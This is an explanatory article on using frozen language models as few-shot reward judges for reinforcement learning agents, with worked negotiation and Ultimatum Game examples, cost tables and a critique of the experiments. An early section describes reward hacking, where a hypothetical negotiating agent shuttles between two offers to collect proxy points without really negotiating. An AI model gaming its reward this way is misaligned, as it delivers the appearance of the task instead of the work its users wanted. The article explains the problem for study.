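# Frozen Language Models as Few-Shot Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Agents

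## Rewards, in-context learning and the idea of a language model as judge

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take. After acting, the agent receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that lead to more reward more likely. For most of the field's history, an engineer wrote a formula for the reward, or people labelled good and bad behaviour to train a model to predict their labels. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, proposed a less laborious source: a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how text continues. The model receives a few examples of what a user wants and outputs whether the agent's latest behaviour fits them, and this output becomes the reward. The agent can be a small network that does not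 process text. Pternea, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree*, a review of work that combines reinforcement learning and large language models, call this the first study to use a large language model for reward design.

### The reinforcement learning loop

Suppose an agent is haggling over a used bicycle for a buyer who will pay at most 100 dollars, and the seller will break off after three rounds. At each step, the agent observes a state (the round number and the seller's current price) and chooses an action (accept, make a counter-offer or walk away). It chooses according to its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The seller's response produces a new state and a reward. An episode is one complete negotiation, from the opening price to a deal or a breakdown.

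Suppose the reward is the number of dollars saved below 100, counted when the deal closes, and zero at every other step. The agent's objective is the return, the sum of all the rewards in an episode with later ones counting for less:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a deal at 90 dollars in the first round gives a return of 10, while waiting until the third round for a deal at 80 dollars gives $0.9^2 \times 20 = 16.2$, so training favours waiting. With $\gamma = 0.7$, the return from waiting falls to 9.8, slightly less than the return from the first-round deal.

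Textbooks call the states, actions, transition probabilities, reward function and discount factor together a Markov decision process. In most current systems the policy is a neural network. The learning algorithm runs many episodes and adjusts the network's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, to raise the expected return. It does not check whether the reward function measures what its designer intended. Pternea and colleagues note that, until recently, most research took the reward function as given and worked on the training algorithms.

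### Why the reward is hard to supply

The reward is easy to write down in a game with a score or a negotiation where only the price matters. It is much harder to write down when the agent should negotiate flexibly, because there is no obvious formula for flexibility. Kwon and colleagues describe two people who each want an agent for a salary negotiation. A working mother fighting for a livable wage may want a stubborn agent, while a new hire who hopes for a good relationship with the company may want a "versatile" one.

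One could give the bicycle agent one point each time it changes its offer, since flexible negotiators adjust their offers. An agent trained on that reward may alternate between 60 and 61 dollars until the seller leaves, collecting points without negotiating. A penalty for reversing direction would stop this, but an agent that raises its offer by one cent per round would still score well.

The true reward is the reward that the user's actual objective would assign to a behaviour. For the flexible negotiator it exists, if anywhere, in the buyer's judgement of particular negotiations, and it is usually unavailable during training. The proxy reward is the one the agent trains on, in this case the point for each changed offer. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward through behaviour that does not earn the true reward, as the shuttling does. The agent need not intend to cheat, because the algorithm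 reinforces whatever raises the proxy reward. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes writing rewards by hand as a slow cycle of trial and error that requires expertise and can still leave loopholes for the agent to exploit.

If the only reward in a long task comes at the end, an untrained agent may almost never reach it and so have little to learn from. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards for apparent progress, which is called reward shaping. But these rewards can steer the agent towards inferior policies, as *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) points out.

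Instead of writing a formula, designers can learn the reward from people. People label behaviours as good or bad, or say which of two they prefer, and a separate model learns to predict their answers. This removes the need to define versatility, but the model needs many labels and cannot be trained on a single example. Kwon and colleagues add that designers must collect the data again for a new user with a different aim. *CoRe* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, still lists the number of human preference labels needed as a main obstacle on complex tasks.

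### In-context learning and the central idea

Large language models offer a way to avoid the labelling because they can take on a task from the prompt alone, which is the text they receive as input. A user puts instructions or worked examples in the prompt, and the model continues in the same pattern. This process, called in-context learning, involves no gradient updates, the steps that change a network's weights in ordinary training.

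A few-shot prompt contains a handful of worked examples. For the bicycle agent, it might contain three short accounts of past negotiations, each with the buyer's "yes" or "no" on whether the agent was flexible enough, followed by a fourth account with the answer left blank. A zero-shot prompt contains only a description, such as "the negotiator should respond to the other side's offers". Kwon and colleagues recommend examples when the aim is hard to define, and a short phrase when it is a well-known concept such as Pareto-optimality. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can improve it for one party without making it worse for another.

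The central idea follows directly. Write $E$ for the user's judged examples, $x$ for a description of some new behaviour by the agent, and $M$ for a language model whose weights stay fixed, or frozen. The proxy reward is then

$$\hat{r}_E(x) = g(M(E, x)),$$

where $g$ turns the model's verdict into a number, for instance 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The model $M$ is the judge. The user writes the examples once, before training, and from then on the judge's verdicts on new behaviour take the place of the formula or the human labeller.

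Kwon and colleagues argue that training on internet-scale text makes language models good at in-context learning and gives them common-sense expectations about human behaviour. The proposal depends on this empirical claim. A person who sees two negotiations labelled "versatile" can infer what the label means from experience with people, and the hope is that a language model acting as judge can infer it from the text it was trained on.

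Whether this counts as learning a reward depends partly on how the term is used, because the judge's weights don't change. Conventional reward learning uses labelled data to set the weights of a reward model, which then computes the reward for each new behaviour. A frozen judge instead takes the labelled data as input every time it runs. In both cases, the labelled behaviours determine a function that assigns rewards to unlabelled behaviours, and different labels can produce a different function, so in that sense the method learns a reward.

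In-context learning does not permanently change the judge, however. Removing the examples from the prompt removes everything specific to the user, which makes it easy to switch to another user. The judge also learns nothing from the thousands of episodes it evaluates, so it can repeat an early mistake throughout training. Where the few examples leave the user's preferences unclear, the judge falls back on its earlier training, which may lead to a different judgement from the user's.

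### How the method differs from its neighbours

Several other techniques combine language models with reinforcement learning, and their names are easy to confuse. Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, sort them by the language model's role, which can be the agent, a planner that breaks a task into sub-goals, or the source of reward. They divide the last role into models that write a reward function as code and models that act as a reward model or help to train one. The frozen judge acts as a reward model. Cao and colleagues make the same distinction, but call reward code "explicit" because it shows how the reward is calculated, and reward models "implicit" because they return only a value.

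In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes reward functions for simulated robots as code. It works from an expert's description of the environment, given as Python classes, and a user's one-sentence goal. An interpreter runs the code and returns any error messages to the model until the function works. For the goal of pushing a chair to a marked spot, the generated code subtracts the distance between the robot's gripper and the chair, adds 2 when the gripper is close and the chair upright, and subtracts 5 when the chair tilts too far. A standard algorithm then trains the policy on this function. Afterwards the user watches a video of the result and can ask for changes, which helps when the original instruction left something out. For example, someone who tells a robot to open a cabinet may not mention that it should pull the handle rather than the edge of the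 door. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained on the generated code did about as well as those trained on experts' code, or better.

Eureka, published by Ma and colleagues in 2023, automates the revision. In each round a language model reads the environment's source code and proposes a batch of reward functions, the system trains a policy on each, and a scoring function picks the best. The language model then receives a summary of how that training went and writes an improved batch. Cardenoso and Caarls point out that people must supply the scoring function, so Eureka improves a reward only where someone can already measure success. No such measure is available for the flexible negotiator.

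*Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to set the parameters of a reward. An optimiser then searches in real time for motions that score well on it, without training a policy.

Code has advantages over a judge because anyone who reads Python can inspect it, and it runs during training without calling a language model. But it must express the aim through variables that the environment exposes. These include distance and tilt but not versatility, at least not in a form that a programmer could look up. Work on code-written rewards continues. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the earlier systems produce overly complex functions because they treat a task as one piece, and splits the task into short stages instead.

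The frozen judge is most similar to the fine-tuned reward model at the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The standard example is the 2022 work of Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI. People rank a language model's answers, and training adjusts a reward model's weights until it scores the preferred answers higher. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score well. Kwon and colleagues distinguish their method from this approach because it requires no fine-tuning and uses a handful of examples instead of a large collection.

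The boundary between learned reward models and language models as judges is not sharp. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of reward sources for language-model training, lists the two separately but notes that judges specially trained to score against a rubric are in effect learned reward models. The company that made a frozen judge may also have trained it on preferences. The method still differs from training a reward model for a particular user, because that user's wishes enter through the prompt rather than the weights. Some hybrids use both routes by having a frozen model compare pairs of behaviours, then training a separate reward network on the comparisons.

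A language model can also be the agent. In GLAM, which Carta and colleagues published in 2023, a language model with 780 million parameters reads a text description of a small grid world and outputs probabilities over the possible actions. Reinforcement learning updates the language model's weights, and Pternea and colleagues report a success rate of 80 per cent after 250,000 training steps. Other language-model agents, such as Reflexion, keep their weights frozen. Reflexion stores written reflections on past failures and adds them to the prompt. When a frozen language model is used as a judge, it never chooses an action, and the agent runs without it once training ends.

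In-context reinforcement learning sounds most like the judge method but works quite differently. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang et al., 2025) defines it through a policy that depends on a context as well as on the current state, $\pi(a \mid s, C)$. The context $C$ typically holds the agent's own past observations and actions, and performance improves as the context grows, although the weights stay fixed. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini et al., 2025) tests this with ordinary language models. The model attempts a task, such as combining four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24, and receives a score. Its next prompt includes all its earlier answers with their scores. The score can come from a rule, a separately trained model or the same language model's own assessment. A language model may therefore supply the reward in this setting, but it is also the agent that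 is supposed to improve.

Researchers disagree on whether the rewards in the prompt help much. Song and colleagues found that performance dropped when they left the rewards out. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) swapped good and bad scores, replaced the scores with random numbers or deleted them, and the improvement over repeated attempts hardly changed. They also tested six models with fixed examples, across 360 combinations of model and programming problem. True rewards beat all three alternatives (swapped rewards, random rewards and a prompt with no examples) in only 14 combinations. However, the models were small and mid-sized, and in 213 combinations the examples brought no improvement for the rewards to explain, so the result may not hold for stronger systems.

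The same group connects its finding to older evidence that models learning in context respond more to the form of their examples than to the labels, though others have since reported evidence against this in larger models. The older evidence raises a concern for the judge method, because users convey much of what they want through the labels.

The table sets the approaches side by side.

| Approach | What supplies the reward | What training changes | When the language model runs |
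|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen judge | A language model with the user's examples in its prompt | The agent | For each behaviour that needs a verdict |
| Reward code, as in Text2Reward and Eureka | A program that the language model wrote | The agent | Before training and between training runs |
| Reward parameters, as in Language to Rewards | A formula whose parameters the language model set | Nothing; an optimiser searches for motions | When the user gives an instruction or correction |
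| Fine-tuned reward model | A model trained on many human preferences | First the reward model, then the agent | For each output that needs a score |
| Language model as agent, as in GLAM | The environment | The language model | At every action |
| In-context reinforcement learning with a language model | A rule, a separate model or the language model itself | No weights; the prompt grows | At every attempt |

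## How the judge is placed in the training loop

To use a language model's judgment as a reward, a designer must convert the agent's behaviour into text and the model's answer into a number. Kwon and colleagues write a small program for each conversion and leave the rest of the reinforcement learning loop unchanged.

### The prompt and the parsers

Write $\Sigma^*$ for the set of all strings of text. The judge is a function $M: \Sigma^* \to \Sigma^*$, which takes a prompt $\rho$ and returns an answer. The prompt consists of four strings joined end to end, $\rho = \rho_1 \oplus \rho_2 \oplus \rho_3 \oplus \rho_4$:

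- $\rho_1$ describes the task, for instance that two people are dividing some books, hats and balls.
- $\rho_2$ conveys what the user wants, through judged examples or a description.
- $\rho_3$ is the behaviour description, an account of what the agent has just done.
- $\rho_4$ asks whether this behaviour meets the user's objective.

A program $f: S \times A \to \Sigma^*$, which Kwon and colleagues call a parser, writes $\rho_3$ from the agent's states and actions. The function $g: \Sigma^* \to \{0, 1\}$, which turns the verdict into a number, is also a parser. Written out in full, the proxy reward is

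$$\hat{r}(s, a) = g\big(M(\rho_1 \oplus \rho_2 \oplus f(s, a) \oplus \rho_4)\big).$$

The function $f$ is defined on a single state and action, but judging whether a negotiator has been repeating herself requires her earlier moves. The definition still works because the state in the negotiation task includes every move so far, so the last state and action contain the whole episode. For other tasks, the framework allows $\rho_3$ to describe only the outcome or to summarize the episode in some other way.

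Kwon and colleagues wrote both parsers by hand for each task, so the method still requires some programming. The task description $\rho_1$ seems to matter least. When they removed it in the Ultimatum Game, a bargaining game described below, the judge's accuracy rose by about 8 per cent when the prompt had one example with an explanation, and fell by about 4 per cent when it had ten examples without explanations.

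Before training, the designer fixes $\rho_1$, $\rho_4$, $f$ and $g$, and the user writes $\rho_2$. Training then repeats five steps:

1. The agent completes an episode with its current policy.
2. The parser $f$ turns the episode into text.
3. The program joins the four strings and sends the prompt to the judge.
4. The parser $g$ searches the answer for "Yes" or "No" and returns 1 or 0. If it finds neither, the program discards the episode and goes back to step 1.
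5. The learning algorithm updates the policy, with the number from $g$ as the reward.

Any reinforcement learning algorithm can carry out the last step, because it receives an ordinary number. The judge may also give a reason for its verdict, but $g$ discards the reason, so the agent learns nothing from it.

### One negotiation from start to finish

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced the negotiation task, DEALORNODEAL, along with 5,808 dialogues between people. Two players see the same pool of books, hats and balls, but each has private values for them. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, and some items have value for both, so they cannot both get all 10. If they fail to agree on a division, both get nothing.

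Lewis and colleagues' agents bargained in English. *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* (Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2021) replaced the sentences with five coded moves, or dialogue acts: propose, insist, agree, disagree and end. To propose or insist, a player also states how many of each item they want. The judge experiments use this version, so the agent, Alice, needs no English. Alice is a small recurrent network that first learns to imitate the human negotiations and then trains against Bob, a fixed network trained on the same data.

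In the original task, Alice's reward is her points. When a judge supplies the reward, the points appear only as text in the behaviour description. Kwon and colleagues print a full prompt for a user who wants a stubborn negotiator. The prompt contains the three judged negotiations at the top of this table, followed by a new one without an answer. Values are listed in the order book, hat, ball.

| Pool | Alice's values | Bob's values | What happened | Points (Alice, Bob) | Stubborn? |
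|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 books, 1 hat, 4 balls | 1, 4, 1 | 0, 6, 1 | Bob asked for the hat and 2 balls. Alice asked for 1 book, the hat and all the balls. Bob asked for the hat alone, Alice repeated her demand, and Bob agreed. | 9, 0 | Yes |
| 2 books, 1 hat, 4 balls | 1, 4, 1 | 4, 2, 0 | Bob asked for both books and the hat. Alice asked for 1 book, the hat and all the balls, and Bob agreed. | 9, 4 | No |
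| 1 book, 4 hats, 1 ball | 3, 1, 3 | 10, 0, 0 | Alice made three different demands while Bob kept asking for the book. Her last demand left him the book, and he agreed. | 7, 10 | No |
| 1 book, 1 hat, 3 balls | 0, 1, 3 | 1, 0, 3 | Bob asked for all the balls and Alice agreed. | 1, 9 | (blank) |

The question "Is Alice a stubborn negotiator?" follows each negotiation. In the first example, the answer is "Yes, because she repeatedly suggested the same proposal", followed by the proposal itself. In the other two, the answer is "No", because she did not repeat a proposal. The dialogue acts in the third example also use numbers (item0, item1, item2) instead of item names, so the judge has to infer which item each number refers to.

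In the new negotiation, Alice keeps the book and the hat, which are worth $0 + 1 = 1$ point to her, while Bob's three balls earn him $3 \times 3 = 9$. Alice made no proposal, so the judge should answer "No", in which case $g$ returns 0.

The learning algorithm in this task is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It makes the agent's moves more likely after an episode that went better than usual, and less likely after one that went worse. The 2021 version of the task gives the move $x_t$, made at step $t$ of a negotiation with $T$ steps, the credit

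$$R(x_t) = \gamma^{T-t}(r - \mu).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the whole negotiation, which is now the judge's 0 or 1, and $\mu$ is the average reward over the negotiations so far. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives moves near the end more credit, because the reward arrives sooner after them. The algorithm then changes the policy's weights $\theta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_{x_t \in X^A} R(x_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{0:t-1}, c_A).$$

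The sum runs over Alice's own moves, $X^A$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and $c_A$ stands for the pool and her private values. Moving the weights along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ makes the move $x_t$ more probable, so negative credit makes it less probable.

Suppose that $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, as in Lewis and colleagues, and that 30 per cent of Alice's earlier negotiations earned a "Yes", so $\mu = 0.3$. Her only move was to agree, at the last step, so its credit is $0.95^0 \times (0 - 0.3) = -0.3$. Suppose also that the policy gave agreeing a probability of 0.6 and the alternative 0.4, and that the update acts directly on the scores behind these probabilities. It lowers the score for agreeing by $0.1 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.012$ and raises the other by the same amount. The probability of agreeing falls from 0.600 to about 0.594.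 In a real network, the same weights are used in many situations, so the change would also affect other negotiations.

Suppose Alice had instead produced the negotiation in the top row of the table during training, and the judge had answered "Yes". She made her demand at steps 2 and 4 of 5, so the two moves would receive credits of $0.95^3 \times 0.7 \approx 0.60$ and $0.95 \times 0.7 \approx 0.67$. Both moves would become more likely, although only the second, which repeated the demand, was stubborn. The verdict covers the whole negotiation, so REINFORCE cannot identify which move earned it. Over many episodes, moves that often appear in accepted negotiations are reinforced more than moves that appear there by chance.

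The formula also implies that Alice cannot learn from a judge that always gives the same answer. If every verdict so far is "No", then $r$ and $\mu$ are both 0 and the update is zero. Imitating people before training helps, provided it produces some stubborn negotiations for the judge to accept.

### Where the experiments depart from the loop

The negotiation task was the only one in which Kwon and colleagues queried the judge while the agent was training. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, here the agent, accepts or rejects. They generated 50 random proposals, collected the judge's answers in a batch, and used the saved answers as the reward for 10,000 training steps, citing limited resources for querying the model. The agent therefore trained on the same 50 proposals they used to measure the judge's accuracy.

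The matrix games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, depart further from the framework. Two players each choose between two actions, so there are four possible outcomes. The prompt lists all four, followed by a question about which of them meet an objective, such as the greatest total welfare. It ends with an instruction to reason step by step and the unfinished sentence "Total welfare is", so that the model begins by defining the term. It doesn't describe anything the agent did, so $\rho_3$ is missing. The answers varied in form, and Kwon and colleagues interpreted them by hand in place of $g$. The language model provided only a list of which outcomes to reward for each game and objective, or 16 lists for four games and four objectives. The agent trained on each list for 500 steps.

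Saving the answers is valid if the judge would give the same answer each time. Kwon and colleagues used text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model, at temperature 0. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each next word, and at 0 the model always takes the most probable one. The same prompt should then produce the same verdict, apart from small variations that rounding on a provider's servers can cause. The setting also hides how close a decision was, since a "Yes" that was only slightly more probable than "No" earns the same reward as one that was much more probable.

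Kwon and colleagues report that the judge rarely gave an answer without a "Yes" or "No". When it did, they skipped the episode in training and left it out of the evaluation, so the published accuracies cover only answers that the parser could read. Skipping these episodes gives the agent no training signal, whereas counting the answers as 0 would teach an agent with an average reward above 0 to avoid whatever produces them.

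Searching for "Yes" or "No" does not work for every prompt in the paper. In the Ultimatum Game prompt with a single explained example, the model answer ends "Therefore, the outcome is desirable" and contains neither word, so the parser for that prompt must use another rule. These details matter when repeating the work, because a parser that misreads a correct answer gives the agent the wrong reward, as a mistaken judge would.

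### What freezing the judge gives and costs

A frozen judge gives the same negotiation the same reward at the start of training and at the end, so any rise in Alice's average reward comes from a change in her behaviour. This would be less certain with human judges, who may become stricter or more tired, or with a reward model that its designers retrain along the way. Bob is frozen too. Lewis and colleagues kept the partner fixed because the language drifted away from human English when they updated both agents.

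A fixed reward also lets researchers repeat a run with the same objective. Kwon and colleagues trained each agent with three random seeds, which determine the chance events in training. With the judge and its prompt held constant, differences between those runs come from the agent's training. Researchers can also compare two learning algorithms on the same reward.

The reward function stays fixed during training only if the model's weights, the prompt, the temperature and both parsers all stay the same. Correcting an example in the prompt halfway through training changes the reward function, just as swapping the model would.

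The drawback of freezing the judge is that it cannot adapt as the agent's behaviour changes. Kwon and colleagues took their example negotiations from an agent trained on the original points, and all three examples in the stubbornness prompt end in a deal. But in a negotiation they print from the trained stubborn agent, Alice makes the same demand four times in a row and then a different one, Bob disagrees, and both get nothing. Training had led to a kind of ending that none of the examples contained, so from then on the judge had to extrapolate. It may extrapolate well (a person would easily call that negotiation stubborn), but nothing in the loop checks whether it does.

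Kwon and colleagues had met a similar problem with Bob in 2021. A fixed partner responded poorly to moves unlike those in its training data, and an Alice trained on points learned to badger it with the same unfair proposals. Their remedy was to find the negotiations with the moves that Bob's network considered least likely, ask an expert to supply better responses, and retrain Bob on the result. (In their experiments, the expert was another network, trained on better data.)

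The same remedy could work for a judge. The program would select unfamiliar behaviour for the user to judge, then add each verdict to the examples in the prompt. The judge's weights could stay frozen, but the reward would change during training, so earlier and later scores would no longer be comparable. A designer can keep the reward stable within each run by revising the prompt only between runs.

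### When the provider withdraws the judge

Kwon and colleagues used text-davinci-002 through OpenAI's service and did not hold its weights, so the model would stay frozen only as long as OpenAI kept offering the same version. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced the model's retirement in July 2023 and shut it down on 4 January 2024, less than a year after the paper appeared. Microsoft offered the model for longer through Azure. *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* set its retirement there for 14 June 2024, after which existing installations would stop returning valid answers.

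OpenAI is also retiring the replacements it recommended. It suggested replacing text-davinci-002 with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which is now due to shut down on 28 September 2026. One of the suggested successors to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was gpt-5-mini, whose August 2025 version is due to shut down on 11 December 2026.

Whether the experiments can be repeated exactly depends on the task. In the Ultimatum Game and the matrix games, the saved answers are the complete reward function, so anyone with the files can train new agents exactly as before. In the negotiation task, each new run produces new negotiations that need to be judged, and the original model is no longer available. Researchers can give the same prompt to another model, but they have to measure that model's accuracy separately.

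Withdrawal of a model rarely interrupts a training run. OpenAI keeps a deprecated model available until its shutdown date and promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, though previews may get as little as two weeks. An update during training is harder to notice. Some model names are aliases for a particular dated version, as OpenAI's gpt-4-turbo-preview was for gpt-4-0125-preview. If the provider points the alias at a newer version halfway through training, the agent starts to learn from a different reward function even though the designer's code hasn't changed, and the running average $\mu$ would then mix the verdicts of two judges.

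Requesting a dated version by name avoids this problem until the provider withdraws it. A more durable solution is to keep a copy of a model whose weights are public. Kwon and colleagues tried this kind of model, GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, but the agents trained with it were on average 49 per cent less accurate. Much stronger models with public weights now exist, so a researcher starting today would lose far less accuracy by running the judge locally.

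### How many calls, and at what cost

Providers charge by the token, a word or part of a word. The stubbornness prompt is roughly 700 tokens long, and the ten-example Ultimatum Game prompt is about the same length. An estimate of 800 tokens per call leaves room for longer negotiations and the answer. Kwon and colleagues trained each negotiator with one pass through 250 sets of items and values, which means 250 calls if each set produces one negotiation. Lewis and colleagues used a longer training run of 4,086 simulated conversations.

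The table uses the price that OpenAI listed for text-davinci-002, 20 dollars per million tokens.

| Training run | Judge calls | Tokens (millions) | Cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game with 50 saved answers | 50 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Ultimatum Game with a call at each of 10,000 steps | 10,000 | 8 | 160 |
| Negotiation, 250 episodes | 250 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Negotiation, 4,086 episodes | 4,086 | 3.3 | 65 |
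| Hypothetical run of one million episodes | 1,000,000 | 800 | 16,000 |

With four negotiating styles and three seeds each, the 250-episode run takes 3,000 calls and costs 48 dollars. The cost of any of these runs on another model is the number of tokens, in millions, multiplied by that model's rate. For example, OpenAI listed gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, a 2023 model since withdrawn, at 1.50 dollars per million input tokens and 2 dollars per million output tokens. At those rates, a million episodes would cost about 1,200 dollars. This estimate assumes short answers. A model that reasons at length before each verdict can produce more text than it reads, and output usually costs more per token.

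The task description and three examples make up about four-fifths of the tokens in the stubbornness prompt, and the program resends them with every call. Asking for only one verdict per episode keeps the total number of tokens down. A negotiation can last up to 100 steps, so asking after every step could turn 250 calls into 25,000.

For long runs, waiting for the language model's answers may be a bigger obstacle than their price. If each answer takes one second and the program makes its calls one after another, 250 calls take about four minutes and a million take more than eleven days. Running many episodes in parallel shortens the wait.

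## What a few examples tell the judge

Kwon and colleagues gave the judge between one and ten examples of what a user wanted. A set that small fits many different rules, and which of them the judge applies depends on its earlier training.

### Ten offers and one threshold

The Ultimatum Game is simple enough that we can calculate how much ten examples leave undecided. Suppose a user wants her agent to reject any offer below 30 per cent of the money and accept the rest. She judges ten random offers. Among them, the highest she wants rejected is 24 per cent, and the lowest she wants accepted is 41 per cent. Every threshold between 24 and 41 per cent fits her answers.

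If the judge applies a threshold $\hat{t}$ instead of the true threshold $t = 30$, it misjudges the offers between the two. If new offers are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, it misjudges a fraction $|\hat{t} - t|/100$ of them.

| Threshold the judge applies | New offers misjudged | Expected errors in 50 offers |
|---|---|---|
| 24 per cent | 6 per cent | 3 |
| 32.5 per cent, the middle of the gap | 2.5 per cent | 1.25 |
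| 41 per cent | 11 per cent | 5.5 |

If every threshold in the gap is equally likely, the average error is

$$\frac{1}{17}\left(\int_{24}^{30}(30-\hat{t})\,d\hat{t} + \int_{30}^{41}(\hat{t}-30)\,d\hat{t}\right) = \frac{18 + 60.5}{17} \approx 4.6 \text{ per cent.}$$

A gap of 17 points is typical. With $n$ random offers and a true threshold at the fraction $\tau$, the average width of the gap is

$$\frac{2 - \tau^{n+1} - (1-\tau)^{n+1}}{n+1},$$

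which comes to 18 points for ten offers and $\tau = 0.3$. Twenty offers would reduce it to 9.5 points. The user can do much better by choosing the offers herself. Each time she judges the offer in the middle of the gap, she halves it, so four more answers would shrink 17 points to about one.

Kwon and colleagues suggest examples for users who can't name an exact percentage, such as 32.4%. But ten random examples only narrow the percentage to a range of about 18 points.

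The calculation also assumes that the judge looks for a single percentage threshold, which the examples do not establish. If all ten examples use a 10-dollar pot, "reject less than 3 dollars" fits them as well as "reject less than 30 per cent". With a 100-dollar pot, the two rules give different results for every offer from 3 dollars to just under 30, or 27 per cent of offers if they are evenly spread. More examples with a 10-dollar pot would not distinguish the rules.

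Relying on the judge to prefer the percentage rule would be risky, because the size of the pot can affect what language models do. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie* (Becker Friedman Institute, 2026) reports that language models playing the Ultimatum Game kept more for themselves when splitting 10,000 dollars than when splitting 10. This result concerns the models' own play rather than their verdicts on others.

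### The Ultimatum Game experiment

Kwon and colleagues tested the objectives of five users. The first rejects offers below 30 per cent of the pot, and the second rejects offers below 60 per cent. The third rejects unfair offers worth less than 10 dollars, and the fourth rejects unfair offers worth less than 100 dollars, but each accepts unfair offers above that amount. The fifth accepts only an equal split.

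The main prompt contained ten randomly generated splits, each with the second player's response and a "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether the outcome was desirable. A shorter prompt contained one of these splits, followed by a brief explanation. The judge then labelled 50 other random offers, and its answers served as rewards for an agent trained with DQN, an algorithm that learns to estimate the return from each action.

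For comparison, the researchers trained a small supervised neural network, with one hidden layer of 32 units, on the same examples. This baseline received the splits as numbers, which made its task easier than reading text. The researchers also kept whichever version scored best on the 50 test offers, which gave the baseline a further advantage, since test data should not be used to choose a model.

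The judge and the baseline performed about equally well with ten examples and no explanations, but when given one example and an explanation, the judge remained accurate while the baseline did much worse. In the paper's summary of the task, labelling accuracy averages 0.91 for the judge and 0.67 for the baseline. The corresponding agents have accuracies of 0.90 and 0.67, compared with 1.0 for agents trained on the true reward.

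Both methods scored perfectly on the equal-split objective, but this is weak evidence of learning. Random splits are almost never exactly equal, so a judge that approved of every rejection could also score perfectly.

Fifty offers are also too few to detect small errors. On average, only one of them would fall between 30 and 32 per cent, and the chance that none would is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36 per cent. A judge with its threshold at 32 per cent could therefore get a perfect score for the 30 per cent user.

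### What the explanation gives away

Removing the explanation from the one-example prompt cut labelling accuracy by 31.67 points on average and agent accuracy by 28.8. Kwon and colleagues conclude that language models need far fewer examples because they can learn from explanations, but their published prompt suggests a simpler reason.

In the example, the first player offers $0.22 of a $10 pot and the second rejects it. The explanation is that the second player should reject the offer because it is less than $3, so the outcome is desirable. This gives the judge the user's threshold, 30 per cent of the pot, and the judge only has to compare each new offer with it.

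The example alone could not have conveyed the user's threshold. A user who rejects offers below 30 per cent and one who rejects offers below 60 per cent would both approve of rejecting an offer of 0.22 dollars, so without the explanation they would submit the same prompt and receive the same verdicts. Any verdict on an offer between 30 and 60 per cent would be wrong for one of them. If offers were evenly spread, the judge's average accuracy for the two users could not exceed 85 per cent, however capable the model.

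Even the ten-example prompt includes some description of the desired outcome. Before each question, it states that "A desirable outcome is defined as one where P2 punishes P1's selfish behavior", where P1 makes the offer and P2 responds. Kwon and colleagues say they did not mention the user's true objective, and this sentence gives no threshold for rejecting an offer. But the judge can infer from it that rejecting low offers is good and rejecting generous ones is not, which the baseline had to learn from the labels.

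The one-example comparison reasonably compares two ways for a user to state her wishes, since typing a sentence takes less effort than labelling more offers. But it is an unfair comparison of how much each method learns from an example, because only the judge received the threshold. A one-line program that compares the offer with 3 dollars would have matched the judge. The ten-example condition comes closer to giving both methods the same information, and the judge had no clear advantage there.

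### Varying the "Stubborn" prompt

Explanations mattered in the negotiation task too. Kwon and colleagues varied the prompt for a stubborn negotiator one part at a time, and measured labelling accuracy with three versions of each part and three seeds.

| Part of the prompt that changed | Versions | Average labelling accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original prompt | 0.97 |
| Keyword | "Headstrong", "obstinate", "froward" | 0.91 |
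| Example negotiations | New sets with mixed, all-"Yes" or all-"No" labels | 0.93 |
| Explanations | A good set, a poor set, none | 0.79 |
| Supervised baseline | Same three examples, no explanations | 0.58 |

The judge still performed well with an archaic synonym and with examples that all had the same label. Since the three new sets of examples averaged 0.93, none can have scored below about 0.79. Changing the explanations hurt performance the most. The original explanations depend on whether Alice repeated her proposal, which is also how the researchers define stubbornness. They therefore amount to a definition, although the researchers write that they gave the judge only examples and no definitions.

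The researchers also measured how many more labels the baseline needed to roughly match the judge's accuracy with three examples. They added negotiations to its training set, with equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" labels, and found that it needed hundreds more. Using the judge spares the user from supplying those labels.

The experiment does not show how much of the saving comes from the judge's earlier language training and how much from the explanations in its prompt. The judge had already learned the meaning of words such as "repeatedly", and the explanations specified what to look for. The baseline, a recurrent network trained from scratch, had to learn from the labels that it should compare Alice's proposals with one another. In the Ultimatum Game, where the rule was simple and the ten-example prompt had no explanations, ten examples were enough for the baseline too.

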